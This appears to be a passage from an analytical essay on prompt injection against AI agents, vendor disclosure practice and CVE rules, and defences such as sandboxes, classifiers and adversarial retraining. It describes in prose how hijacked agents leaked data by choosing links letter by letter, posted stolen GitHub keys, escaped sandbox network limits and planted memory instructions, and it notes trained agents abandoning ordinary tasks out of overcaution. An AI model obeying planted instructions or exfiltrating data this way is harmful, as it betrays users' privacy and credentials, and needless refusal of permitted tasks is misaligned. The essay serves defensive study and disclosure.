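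When an agent does ask for permission, people nearly always give it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests, up from the earlier 93%. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented. They seem to give less attention to the small, frequent requests, even though one of those may be the request that sends the data out.

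Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous approval request, using 1,053 paid testers who believed they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, although nothing dangerous would run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A more capable agent takes more steps, so when people supervise it by approving requests, its later steps get the weakest checks.

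The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code or data at risk, so people may be more careful at their own jobs. But many users have stopped checking. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions begin with permission checks bypassed.

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and risky) reviews each action in the user's place. It blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, and its performance didn't decline during long sessions. In a separate evaluation commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each against Claude models in auto mode. None of the 720 attempts succeeded. The attacks had been developed against the older Opus 4.7.

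Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but he wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that any version could stop a software package whose instructions tell the agent to run a second, malicious package as an ordinary setup step. The second package could send out everything it could reach. Still, the evidence favours the classifier over a tired person, and a vendor that removes human approval without adding a good automated check loses even the small protection people provide.

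### The forged click in Claude for Chrome

The severity of a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, depends on a setting. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Manifold Security found the flaw in May. A button on claude.ai can start any of nine preset tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. The extension doesn't check whether a person clicked the button, so another extension that can run code on claude.ai can forge the click.

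By default, Claude asks the user before reading anything, and Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 (high). If the user has turned on "Act without asking", the task runs immediately, and the rating rises to 9.6 (critical) even though the faulty code is the same. A vendor that adds a mode like this should therefore rescore its known flaws before release.

The difference between the ratings depends on how well the approval request works. If browser users behaved like Anthropic's paid testers, who refused about one dangerous command in seven, the default mode would be much less protective than its lower rating suggests. Browser users might do better, because a request to read their email would look odd if they hadn't started the task. The attacker would also need some way to collect what Claude read, since the forged click only starts the task.

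In April, the security firm LayerX had found ClaudeBleed, a flaw that let other extensions give Claude for Chrome their own instructions. Anthropic had then reduced the danger by limiting outside callers to the nine tasks, so an attacker could no longer write the request. It closed Manifold's report because it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix". Combining related reports is reasonable, but the fix was still missing on 14 July, eight versions after the one Manifold had tested. Hexnode notes that Anthropic has since renamed the two modes, which doesn't affect how the forged click works.

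Manifold also reported that the extension's side panel would start without permission checks if its web address contained a particular setting. Anthropic closed that report as informative because only the extension could create such an address, and it did so only for tasks that the user had already chosen to run unattended. That assessment is fair as long as no other program can create the address. If a later bug made that possible, an attacker could combine it with the forged click and avoid the approval request even in the default mode.

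### Can a sandbox make the newer product safer?

A more capable product can be safer than an older one if its designers limit what it can reach. Claude Code's sandbox blocks network access by default. If its display doesn't load outside pictures either, Claude Code is better protected against the picture leak than Claude's chat product was in July 2023, even though it can run programs. Anthropic also found that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, because the agent can do routine work without asking. Users who see fewer prompts may pay more attention to each one.

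This advantage depends on the sandbox covering every exit, which Copilot Cowork's didn't. The picture leak bypassed it because Teams or Outlook, which were outside the sandbox, loaded the pictures. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* describes another exit, a service that copied files in and out of the sandbox. It had internet access and would fetch any address that code in the sandbox gave it. A malicious skill could use the service to receive an attacker's commands and send back emails, files and chat history. Pressing the stop button didn't help, because programs already running in the background continued. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 24 June 2026, and Microsoft confirmed on 19 August that it had been mitigated.

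Even an imperfect limit can reduce the harm. Claude's chat product has a tool for fetching web pages, and Anthropic designed it to refuse addresses that Claude had made up, since these could contain private data. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul got around this rule with a website full of links, one for each letter. The tool could follow links on pages it had already fetched, so hidden instructions could make Claude spell out private facts by choosing which links to open. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer, a breach of privacy but far less than a folder of financial documents. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages.

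OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, also tries to stop data from leaving. It limits outgoing network requests with fixed rules, so its protection doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack. Hidden instructions can still distort ChatGPT's answers. The mode makes the product less useful, so Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security, recommends it for people at elevated risk. Willison welcomed the mode but inferred that the default settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker from stealing data.

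Closing the exits doesn't protect files that a hijacked agent can change. Folder permissions in Claude Cowork can reduce that risk by making a folder read-only, or by letting Claude edit files but not delete them. Anthropic designed Cowork's original virtual machine so that Claude could reach only the chosen folder "until the user adds connectors". With the illustrative numbers, an agent with six entries, eight assets and no exits has no leak paths, fewer than the chat product's four. If its user then connects the team messaging service, and nothing restricts where the agent can send messages, the limit rises to 7 × 9 × 1 = 63.

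## How should a flaw be disclosed when several products share it?

The picture leak exposed a few chat messages in one product and a week of documents in another, so a researcher who reports a flaw like this to a single vendor may leave the people most at risk uninformed. Software companies have well-tested procedures for flaws in shared parts, but these rely on the part having a version number and an owner who can repair it, which often isn't the case for a tendency in a shared model.

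### Disclosure in ordinary software

The usual handbook is *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. After receiving a private report, the vendor reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is and prepares a fix before the agreed publication date. If many vendors are involved, or one of them doesn't answer, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can pass messages between them and set a common date.

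Two international standards cover the vendor's side. ISO/IEC 29147 describes how to receive reports from outsiders and publish advisories, which are notices listing the affected products and what users should do. ISO/IEC 30111 describes the vendor's internal work between those two steps.

Deadlines keep a vendor from postponing publication forever. CERT/CC normally publishes 45 days after it first tries to contact the vendor, whether or not a fix exists. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days, plus another 30 for users to update if the vendor fixes the flaw in time. In July 2025 it began a trial of publicly naming the affected product within a week of reporting a flaw, without giving technical details. One aim was to alert makers of downstream products that a fix they would need was coming.

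A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) is an organisation that may assign CVE identifiers, and it is often the vendor itself. OpenAI is a CNA. Anthropic became one on 28 July 2026, according to *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026). If a flaw is already public and the responsible CNA declines to assign an identifier or does not respond for 72 hours, the CVE Program has to decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability and, if so, have another CNA assign the identifier.

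The CVE Program's current rules, in force since 25 August 2026, do not let a CNA refuse an identifier solely because the product is an AI system or a cloud service. They also recommend public disclosure when a flaw could do significant harm, or when anyone besides the vendor has to act or assess the risk, which is true of most flaws in shared parts.

### Where a shared model does not fit

"Claude" can mean any of several models, versions and modes, which people reach through Anthropic's website, its API or another company's product, such as Cursor. In *FLARE-AI*, a study of how people report AI flaws (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), developers said that to fix a problem they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and where the user is. Most reporting forms ask only for the model's name, or leave the rest to a free-text box.

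A hosted product can also change without its users installing anything, so there may be no version number to list as the fixed version. A CVE record can give dates instead, and the CVE format has a tag for products that exist only as online services.

The flaw can be hard to reproduce because an attack may succeed only some of the time. If an attack works once in twenty attempts on average, an engineer who tries it five times has a 77% chance of never seeing it succeed (0.95^5). A useful report would therefore state the number of attempts, the number of successes, and the settings used.

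The hardest question is who is responsible for the flaw. The CVE rules cover products that are vulnerable because of how they use another product's functionality. If that functionality can be used securely, each vulnerable product gets its own identifier, because its developers could have avoided the problem. If it can't, they all share one identifier. When the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) is unsure, it should assign separate identifiers.

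The rule is fairly clear for invisible text. An application can handle the characters securely by filtering them out, so every product that fails to do so has its own vulnerability. This agrees with Anthropic's view that developers who build on Claude should do the filtering.

It is much less clear whether prompt injection in general should get one identifier or several. No filter removes it, which suggests a single identifier for the model. But a developer can use a hijackable model fairly safely by keeping secrets away from it, which suggests an identifier for each product that gives the model access to secrets. Because the case is uncertain, the rule favours separate identifiers for the products, and the model would get none.

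Many specialists would accept that result. NVIDIA argues that an individual model is usually the wrong scope for a CVE, because the real vulnerabilities are in the frameworks and applications around the model. The CVE Program's AI working group reached a similar view while drafting a guide to when AI flaws, including prompt injection, should get identifiers, according to the program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*. But when the group surveyed its members on specific cases, the CVE Program (2025) reported "surprisingly mixed results".

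Separate identifiers help a company that wants to know whether one of its products has a flaw. They are less useful to someone who wants to know what else might have it, because thirty records for thirty products look like unrelated mistakes. The rules direct CNAs to explain how identifiers are related where that would be useful, so a CNA could link the records without giving the model a separate identifier.

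Under another rule, getting past a detection method that everyone knows is imperfect should not normally count as a vulnerability. This would usually exclude a reworded request that a model fails to refuse. It would not exclude a mistake in the code that enforces a sandbox, such as the two in Claude Code's sandbox.

### Two holes in one sandbox

Claude Code's network sandbox became generally available on 20 October 2025. Users could list the addresses that programs in the sandbox were allowed to contact. An empty list was the strictest setting and was supposed to block every address, but a mistake in the code made it turn the restriction off, so programs could contact any address on the internet.

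The faulty code was in sandbox-runtime, a library that Anthropic publishes separately and uses in Claude Code. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) credits the GitHub user bendrucker with reporting the flaw. Aonan Guan, who leads cloud and AI security at Wyze Labs, found it independently a few days later. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* dates the fix in Claude Code to 26 November, so the flaw had been open for 37 days.

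The CVE applied only to the library. Guan asked for a separate CVE for Claude Code, but Anthropic refused, saying "the root cause is in the library". He objected that most Claude Code users don't know the library exists. Teams that had relied on the setting could not tell that their sandbox had been off, and nobody told them afterwards.

Anthropic was right about the identifier, since products that share vulnerable code must share one CVE. Guan had cited a precedent from December 2025, when a critical flaw in React, a library for building web pages, also affected Next.js, a framework built on it. Each product got its own identifier, but the Next.js one was withdrawn on 3 December as a duplicate (GCVE, 2025).

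The same precedent supports Guan's position on notifying users. *CVE-2025-66478*, the advisory from the downstream product Next.js, names the upstream flaw and explains which applications it affects. The developers soon added a tool for updating those applications. The CVE rules similarly recommend that a product's advisory cite the library's identifier. Anthropic could have listed Claude Code under the existing CVE and published a short notice for its users.

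The second flaw affected users who had used a wildcard to approve a group of addresses, such as every address ending in a company's domain. The sandbox's filter and the operating system parsed certain malformed addresses differently, so the filter matched an approved ending while the operating system connected to an attacker's server. An attacker who hijacked Claude with hidden instructions could use this to send out anything the sandbox could read, including login credentials.

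Guan reported this flaw on 3 April 2026, and Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate of an internal finding. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that it had published the corrected library code on 27 March and included it in Claude Code on 31 March. Guan accepts this timeline in *Even Claude agrees* (Lyons, 2026), but he complains that the flaw, which had been there since the sandbox's release, got no CVE, advisory or mention in the release notes.

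Anthropic's reply settles who found the flaw first, and so whether Guan was due a reward, but it doesn't explain how users were meant to learn about the flaw. A spokesperson correctly said that "anyone can view" the code change, but the people most likely to study changes to an obscure library are security researchers and attackers. The fix was public for four days while the current version of Claude Code still had the flaw, and anyone who had pinned their installation to an older version remained exposed for longer.

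Guan argues that "shipping a sandbox with a hole is worse than not shipping one", because users think they have a boundary. This goes a little too far, since the second flaw didn't affect people who listed exact addresses, and the sandbox also restricted access to files. But someone who trusts a sandbox will let an agent work with more valuable data, and needs to know if that trust was misplaced. Guan now accepts that it can be reasonable for a vendor not to issue a CVE, "but the advisory is a must".

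It shouldn't matter who finds a flaw first, because the users' risk is the same. But OpenAI (2025), for example, limits its CVE policy to flaws discovered outside its standard internal security processes, so the policy apparently wouldn't cover a flaw like this one, which the vendor's own staff found.

### One attack on three vendors' agents

Guan's other case involved Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent, each with its own vulnerable code. All three work in GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs when someone changes a project or comments on it. They read text that strangers can write, such as the title of a proposed code change. They could also run commands, and they ran in the same environment as the project's secret keys.

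*Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) describes how Guan and two researchers from Johns Hopkins University hid or disguised instructions in that text. The agents collected the keys and posted them on GitHub, where the attacker could read them. The attacker needed no outside server, so limiting the agents to GitHub's address would not have helped. The project's owner didn't have to do anything for the attack to work on Claude and Gemini. Copilot had to be assigned the attacker's request by someone, but the instructions were invisible on the page.

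The vendors responded quite differently.

| Vendor | Response to the report | Reward | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked whether the attack could take keys, then rated it critical (9.4 out of 10) | $100 | Blocked one command and added a warning to the documentation |
| Google | Accepted it | $1,337 | Added protective instructions to the agent's prompt |
| GitHub | Closed it as a known issue, then reopened it | $500 | Said it was exploring further restrictions |

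GitHub first told Guan that it could not reproduce the attack and that the issue posed no significant security risk. He replied with evidence from Copilot's code that GitHub had tried to keep those keys away from the agent. GitHub then reopened the report, though it still called the problem an "architectural limitation".

None of these changes removed the cause. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Guan thinks the attack on Anthropic's agent would still work in principle with different wording, although he didn't attempt a full bypass. Google's agent kept the same tools. Guan would have given each agent only the tools and keys its job required.

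No vendor issued a CVE or an advisory. Anthropic received the first report in October 2025, and Guan published in April 2026. In *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026), Guan says he knows that some users are still on vulnerable versions. Without a CVE, the scanners that companies use to find vulnerable software have nothing to look for, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*.

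Anthropic's documentation does warn that the agent "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted code changes. Someone setting up the agent may well read this candid warning, but people who set it up earlier have little reason to return to the documentation. The restriction also makes the agent less useful as a security reviewer, because changes from strangers are the ones a project most needs to check.

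Many projects may never have been at risk, because GitHub by default does not give a project's secrets to jobs that start from an outsider's copy of the code. Some projects change this setting, and an advisory could have told owners which settings to check.

Under the CVE rules, these would be three vulnerabilities, because each product has its own vulnerable code. All three products relied on the assumption that an agent could safely read strangers' text in the same place as the keys. Since they shared an assumption and not a component, there was no upstream maker to notify, and Guan and his colleagues reported the finding to each vendor in turn. Guan expects that it also applies to agents that handle workplace messages, email or software releases, whose makers would have had to learn of it from his post.

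### What vendors accept, and how they close reports

A bug bounty is a payment for reporting a flaw. Each vendor decides which flaws qualify, and whether a prompt injection qualifies depends mostly on its consequences.

According to Longpre and colleagues, Google's bounty programme accepts three of the four kinds of prompt attack it recognises. It sends the fourth, which only makes a model produce forbidden content, to other channels. OpenAI has one form for security vulnerabilities, run by Bugcrowd, and another for harmful content, and some problems could go to either. Anthropic takes security reports through HackerOne and has treated data theft by prompt injection as in scope since it corrected its answer to Johann Rehberger. Microsoft's severity guide for AI systems similarly counts an injection as a vulnerability if it takes another user's data or acts in their name, but not if it only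 alters the text of an answer.

Comment and Control met this standard at all three vendors, and all three paid. But each vendor's programme covers only its own products. A researcher who finds a flaw in four vendors' products has to fill in four forms, and a company that built on one of those products may never be told about the flaw.

Vendors also close reports for reasons that can be accurate and still leave users exposed.

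| Label | Case | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety issue | File uploads from Claude.ai | Anthropic accepted the report five days later |
| Intended behaviour | Back door in Antigravity | Google filed a bug after the researchers published |
| Informative | Keys exposed by Copilot Agent | GitHub reopened the report and paid |
| Duplicate | Second flaw in Claude Code's sandbox | The fix was already out, but without an advisory |

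The vendor changed its position in three of the four cases, after the researcher objected or published. These cases are not a fair sample, since researchers seldom write about a report that a vendor closed for good reason. But they show that a closed report isn't reliable evidence that a part is safe to reuse.

The labels also don't show what a flaw allows or under what conditions, which a downstream developer needs to know before reusing the part. "Duplicate" means that the vendor already knows about the flaw, and "informative" means that it plans no direct fix. "Intended behaviour" means that the vendor wanted one product to work that way, but the same behaviour may be dangerous in another product. The developer usually can't see the report to find out more.

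### Proposals for sharing reports

A year before FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues set out a general remedy in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They proposed standard flaw reports with rules of conduct for researchers, disclosure programmes that cover more than security and protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and a coordination centre to pass each report to everyone it concerns. The centre matters most for shared flaws, because an attack on one model often works on others.

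FLARE-AI puts part of this into practice. The researchers compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and CERT/CC. The systems' forms had between seven and 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. The researchers found little evidence that AI developers publish reports or share them with competitors, even when competitors' models might well have the same flaw.

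The open-source FLARE-AI form begins with questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone could exploit it deliberately. A third question diverts child sexual abuse material, which may be illegal even to submit. The answers determine which questions follow. Only six fields are required, but a reporter can fill in up to 30. The form produces a file that both people and software can read, and the reporter can keep it or send it in one step to any of dozens of developers, coordinators and incident databases. FLARE-AI does not store reports by default, so it is a poor target for anyone looking for unfixed flaws.

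Researchers tested early versions of FLARE-AI by reporting real flaws they had found before, and the team fixed the points that confused them. It is still unknown whether the system leads to more reports or quicker repairs. Once the reporter names a model, the system can automatically include its developer as a recipient, but Longpre and colleagues leave to future work the flaws that spread through fine-tuning, API dependencies or shared training data. Someone who reports a flaw in Claude through FLARE-AI can reach Anthropic and perhaps Google, but not the many companies whose products run on Claude.

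*CVE Announce* (2026) describes a CVE Program pilot that lets downstream suppliers explain, in an upstream flaw's record, how the flaw affects their own products. In the sandbox case, Claude Code's exposure could have appeared in the library's record. However, the pilot helps only when a flaw has a record, and a tendency in a model usually doesn't have one.

### What a shared flaw should require

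These cases support three requirements, apart from any legal duty to report.

The upstream owner and its known downstream users should hear about the flaw. Under the CVE rules, a vendor that finds a flaw in a library it uses must notify the library's maker if that maker is a CVE Numbering Authority, and should make a reasonable effort to do so otherwise. The rules contain no matching duty to notify downstream users. The finder usually can't notify them, because only the upstream company knows who its customers are. Anthropic, for example, has the names of the companies that use its API and could write to them. Nobody has a complete list of who uses a piece of open-source code, so a public advisory is needed to reach those users.

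An advisory should name every affected product, including the vendor's own. The vendor can mark products it hasn't finished checking as "unknown", a status that CVE records already allow. For a hosted model, which may have no version number, the advisory should give the model's name, the dates and the relevant settings. It should also state the condition that makes a product vulnerable, so that makers the vendor has never heard of can check their own products. For Comment and Control, the condition would be that an agent that reads text from strangers can also run commands and access secret keys.

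Finally, a vendor should reopen a closed report when the part gains new capabilities. Vendors often close reports for reasons that apply only to the current product. For example, Google declined to fix invisible text in Gemini because an attacker would have to deceive the user, which isn't true of an agent that reads email unprompted. If the vendor records such a reason as a condition ("closed because a person must paste the text"), any team that removes the condition knows which reports to reopen. This fits the CVE rules, under which changes over time can create a new vulnerability in an old product.

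The last requirement would have made the biggest difference to Claude Cowork. Cowork didn't exist when Rehberger reported the upload flaw, so no advisory in October 2025 could have listed it as an affected product. But a report that stayed linked to the allowlist entry would have come up again when Anthropic gave a second product the same entry.

### Does publication help attackers?

Disclosing a flaw can help attackers, and the danger depends on what the vendor has already done. If the vendor has fixed the flaw on its own servers, attackers can no longer exploit it and users don't need to install anything, so disclosure adds little risk. If users have to update, attackers can learn from an advisory that older versions are vulnerable. But when the source code is open, as with sandbox-runtime, they can learn this from the fix anyway, so a vendor that stays quiet mainly keeps the information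 from its own users.

The objection is much stronger when there is no complete fix. Guan's post described his attacks in detail when the vendors had made only narrow changes and the attack on Anthropic's agent probably still worked with new wording. Attackers could learn from the post, but project owners could also protect themselves by taking away the agent's keys or requiring approval for outside contributions. Anthropic had had about six months to tell them this. An earlier advisory could have given that advice without including the wording of the attack, as Rehberger's posts on Windsurf did.

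Telling companies about a flaw privately creates the risk of a leak. If each company told early has an independent 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with five companies and 87% with 200. Even a small group may fail to keep a flaw secret. The makers of computer processors and operating systems kept the Meltdown and Spectre flaws secret for months, but had to publish six days early in January 2018 after outsiders worked out much of the problem from public changes to Linux.

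A vendor can limit this risk by notifying people in stages. It would first tell the few companies that have to build part of the fix. Once the fix is ready, it would tell all the other downstream makers and the public together. A downstream maker that needs time to change its own product could get a warning like Project Zero's, which names the affected component and the expected date but includes nothing that would help an attacker. This is a compromise, since some makers would have only a few days to prepare.

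### Can vendors handle more reports?

Many organizations can't handle the vulnerability reports they already receive. The CVE Program (2026) held an online forum on 30 July about flaws found with AI, and more than 700 people from 70 countries registered. Participants described sharp increases in work, with many duplicates, false positives and reports of flaws that AI had invented. Ken Williams of Broadcom noted that companies may find a flaw themselves and then receive the same finding from outside months later. Anthropic received such a duplicate within days.

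Fixing vulnerabilities takes longer than finding them. Anthropic (2026) reports on its disclosure dashboard that, by 2 November, it had used Claude to find and disclose 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects. It knew of patches for 629 of them, about 12%. Some maintainers may have fixed flaws without telling Anthropic, and others had only recently received their reports. Still, if maintainers can't keep up, fixed disclosure deadlines will pass with more and more flaws unpatched.

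This objection counts against sending every report to everyone. If FLARE-AI makes it easy to send one report to thirty organisations, a careless reporter can waste thirty teams' time. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* suggests a sensible standard. AI companies that look for flaws in other people's software must provide reproducible evidence, have a person validate it, check for duplicates and, where feasible, propose a fix. The same conditions would suit anyone sending a report to several vendors at once.

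The objection is weaker when the notice comes from upstream. If 100 products run on the same model, 100 researchers might each report the same behaviour to a different company, and every company would investigate from the beginning. If the model's maker sent one notice stating the condition that makes a product vulnerable, most of the companies would be able to work out quickly whether their product was affected. Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat told the forum that incomplete component records already make it hard to connect an upstream flaw to the products that contain it, which leads to false alarms and manual checking.

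Reopening old reports would also add work, but only for the team changing the part, and only for reports about that part. If there are too many to investigate again, the team can start with those that involve something the new product adds, such as access to files. Some won't need much investigation. Chris Nims of Capital One told the forum that engineers can spend longer deciding whether a flaw is exploitable than fixing it would take.

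## What counts as a fix when the flaw sits in a shared part?

A vendor might call a shared flaw fixed when the reported attack stops working, when the maker of the part releases a correction, or when every product containing the part has received that correction. These dates can be months apart, and some remedies only ever stop the reported attack. Whether a remedy can do more than that depends mostly on what it changes.

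| Remedy | What it guarantees | Do downstream products receive it automatically? |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the model | At best, a lower chance that the model obeys an attacker | Only if the maker replaces the model that they already use |
| Adding a filter or classifier | Some protection against attacks it recognises | Only if the maker runs it for every customer |
| Changing the environment | A blocked action fails whatever the model does, on the routes the change covers | Rarely, because most products have their own environment |
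| Warning users or changing a default | Nothing from a warning; a safer default protects people who never touch the setting | No, because each product has its own documentation and settings |

Only a change to the environment gives a firm guarantee, because it doesn't depend on the model's judgment. Anthropic gives the example of a credential that never enters the sandbox, so it can't leak from there through a careless user, an inventive model or an attacker. But such guarantees are narrow. The proxy in Claude Cowork rejects an attacker's key regardless of any hidden instructions, yet it doesn't stop data from leaving through a web search.

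Retraining is the easiest remedy to distribute, since one improved model can reach thousands of products. But makers usually release the improved model as a new version, and developers who have tested their products with the old version may keep using it for months. People who run their own copy of an open model have to replace it themselves. A new model also may not remove the flaw. Tenable found several ways to steal users' memories and chat history from ChatGPT that still worked with GPT-5, which was OpenAI's latest model at the time.

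### Does training on more attacks help?

Developers retrain a model against prompt injection by collecting attacks that work on it and teaching it to resist them. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a larger collection sometimes gives a worse defence than a smaller one.

Researchers have compared two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Both use reinforcement learning, or training by reward, to teach a model to write prompt injections. Yin, Geng and colleagues (*PISmith*, 2026) built the first because they thought developers did too little testing against attackers who adapt.

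Both tools attacked a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies on 40 tasks from a different benchmark, using three attacks that neither copy had been trained on. Two of these attacks could rewrite their text about 250 times per task in response to what the agent did.

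They repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, and with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy recorded examples of correct behaviour. They also tried a third attack tool, their own PIPETTE-Red. The table gives the success rate of whichever unseen attack did best.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
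| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four settings. But there were only 40 tasks, and most of the differences amount to one or two tasks. The exception is the first row, where attackers hijacked one copy on 19 tasks and the other on 11. If the two copies were equally robust, a gap that wide would appear by chance in about one comparison in ten. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that the researchers chose these tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them, so the rates are higher than an ordinary user would face. Both copies were also trained, so the comparison doesn't show that training left a model worse off than no training.

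He and colleagues think the tools kept reusing a few tricks, such as telling the agent that the user's task was already finished. Both tools have measures to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy its measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of such attacks may learn to resist only a handful of methods.

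PIPETTE-Red earns an extra reward when a successful attack uses a method it hasn't found before. Its collection was the largest of the three, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B, and gave the best defence in all four settings. Size therefore did no harm by itself, and the variety of attacks probably explains the better defence, although the collections also differed in size and in how the tools sampled attacks. A vendor's statement that it trained a model on thousands of successful attacks means little unless the vendor also says how many methods those attacks used.

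Training can also make an agent worse at its job. After supervised training on RL-Hammer's attacks, Llama completed 15.5% of ordinary tasks, down from 40.2%. An agent that gives up whenever a document looks suspicious will rarely be hijacked, but it will also leave users' tasks unfinished. The researchers' full method, which also trains the agent to check that each action serves the user's request, avoided this loss on both models.

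### Filters and isolation on the same tasks

He and colleagues also tested remedies that leave the model unchanged, using five pre-written attacks on Qwen3-4B. With no defence, the attacks succeeded 33.3% of the time on average. PromptGuard, a filter, reduced this average to 10.3%, but two of the attacks still succeeded 20% and 31% of the time, while the other three almost never got past it. PromptGuard also discards the whole email or web page when it detects an attack, so the agent completed the user's task only 25.5% of the time, compared with 44.5% without the filter.

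CaMeL is closer to a change of environment. One model plans the work from the user's request alone, and a second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text. With CaMeL, attacks succeeded 1.7% of the time and the agent completed 37.1% of the tasks. The full PIPETTE method did better on both measures, at 0.5% and 57.9%.

These results seem to favour retraining over isolation, but none of the five attacks adapted to the defence. When adaptive attackers could make about 250 attempts per task, they succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 harder tasks against models trained with PIPETTE. That was still a large improvement for the worst case, gpt-oss-20b, which attackers had hijacked on 92.5% of the tasks before training. The study did not test CaMeL or the filters against adaptive attacks, so it can't show which remedy best resists a persistent attacker.

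### Fixing an instance and fixing a class

An instance fix stops one attack or closes one route, while a class fix removes a condition that every attack of the same kind needs. PromptGuard's uneven results are typical of a defence that stops some attacks but leaves that condition in place.

The three flaws that let Claude Code run a stranger's code before the user had agreed to anything show what a class fix can look like. In the simplest case, a developer downloads a project to review a proposed change, and the project's settings file defines a hook, a command that Claude Code runs automatically at a certain point. Claude Code read the settings at startup, before asking whether the developer trusted the folder, so the stranger's command ran before the question appeared. According to Anthropic, in the other two cases Claude Code also processed something from the folder too early.

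Anthropic made the same kind of change in all three cases: Claude Code now waits for the user's agreement before reading or running the project's configuration. Blocking only hooks and leaving the rest of the startup process alone would have been an instance fix. The check also stops new settings from running early, as long as developers put them behind it. The need for three repairs suggests that the first did not cover everything that loaded before the prompt, but Anthropic does not give the dates of the individual fixes.

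The fix covers only code that runs before the user agrees, so a user who accepts the prompt without thinking still lets the hook run. It also doesn't protect other companies' coding agents, which have their own startup code. For those, Anthropic offers only advice, which is to treat opening a project, loading its configuration and accepting connections from the same computer like requests from the internet.

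### A fix that lasted eight weeks

The security company Radware found a way to steal data through ChatGPT and, after OpenAI fixed it, found a way around the fix. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes the first attack. It used Deep Research, a mode in which ChatGPT spends up to half an hour gathering information from the web and, with the user's permission, from services such as Gmail.

The attacker sent the victim an email with hidden instructions. When the victim asked for a report on the day's emails, ChatGPT took an employee's name and address from another message, added them to a URL on the attacker's server, and opened it. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer couldn't see or block it. Radware needed several attempts to find instructions that worked, but the final version succeeded every time in repeated tests.

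| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June 2025 | Radware reports ShadowLeak to OpenAI |
| Early August 2025 | OpenAI fixes it without telling Radware |
| 3 September 2025 | OpenAI acknowledges the flaw and marks it resolved |
| 18 September 2025 | Radware publishes ShadowLeak |
| 26 September 2025 | Radware reports ZombieAgent, which gets around the fix |
| 16 December 2025 | OpenAI fixes ZombieAgent |
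| 8 January 2026 | Radware publishes ZombieAgent |

OpenAI's first fix allowed ChatGPT to open links only exactly as it had received them, so it could no longer attach private data to a web address. Radware's *ZombieAgent* explains how the researchers got around this by supplying a set of ready-made links, one for each letter and digit and one for a space. ChatGPT spelled out the stolen text by opening the link for each character in turn, without altering any of them.

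The rule failed because an agent can send information by choosing which links to open, as well as by writing data into them. Each choice among 37 links conveys about 5.2 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 37), enough for one character, so a 40-character home address takes 40 requests. The method was not entirely new to OpenAI, since Johann Rehberger had leaked text from ChatGPT one character at a time through image links in 2023.

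ZombieAgent got around another restriction. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from using its memory in a chat where it had already used a connector, but ChatGPT could still read its memory first and use the connector afterwards. Radware used a shared file to plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory. ChatGPT then leaked data before answering each message, even in new chats.

OpenAI's second, broader response limited which links from emails the agent could open, according to Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*. This is closer to a class fix, because it restricts the choice of links as well as changes to them. But Radware had warned that instructions could also arrive in shared documents, calendar entries or messages, and a rule about emails may not cover those. In 2026 Check Point Research described another way for data to leave ChatGPT, through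 a hidden route out of the environment where it runs code.

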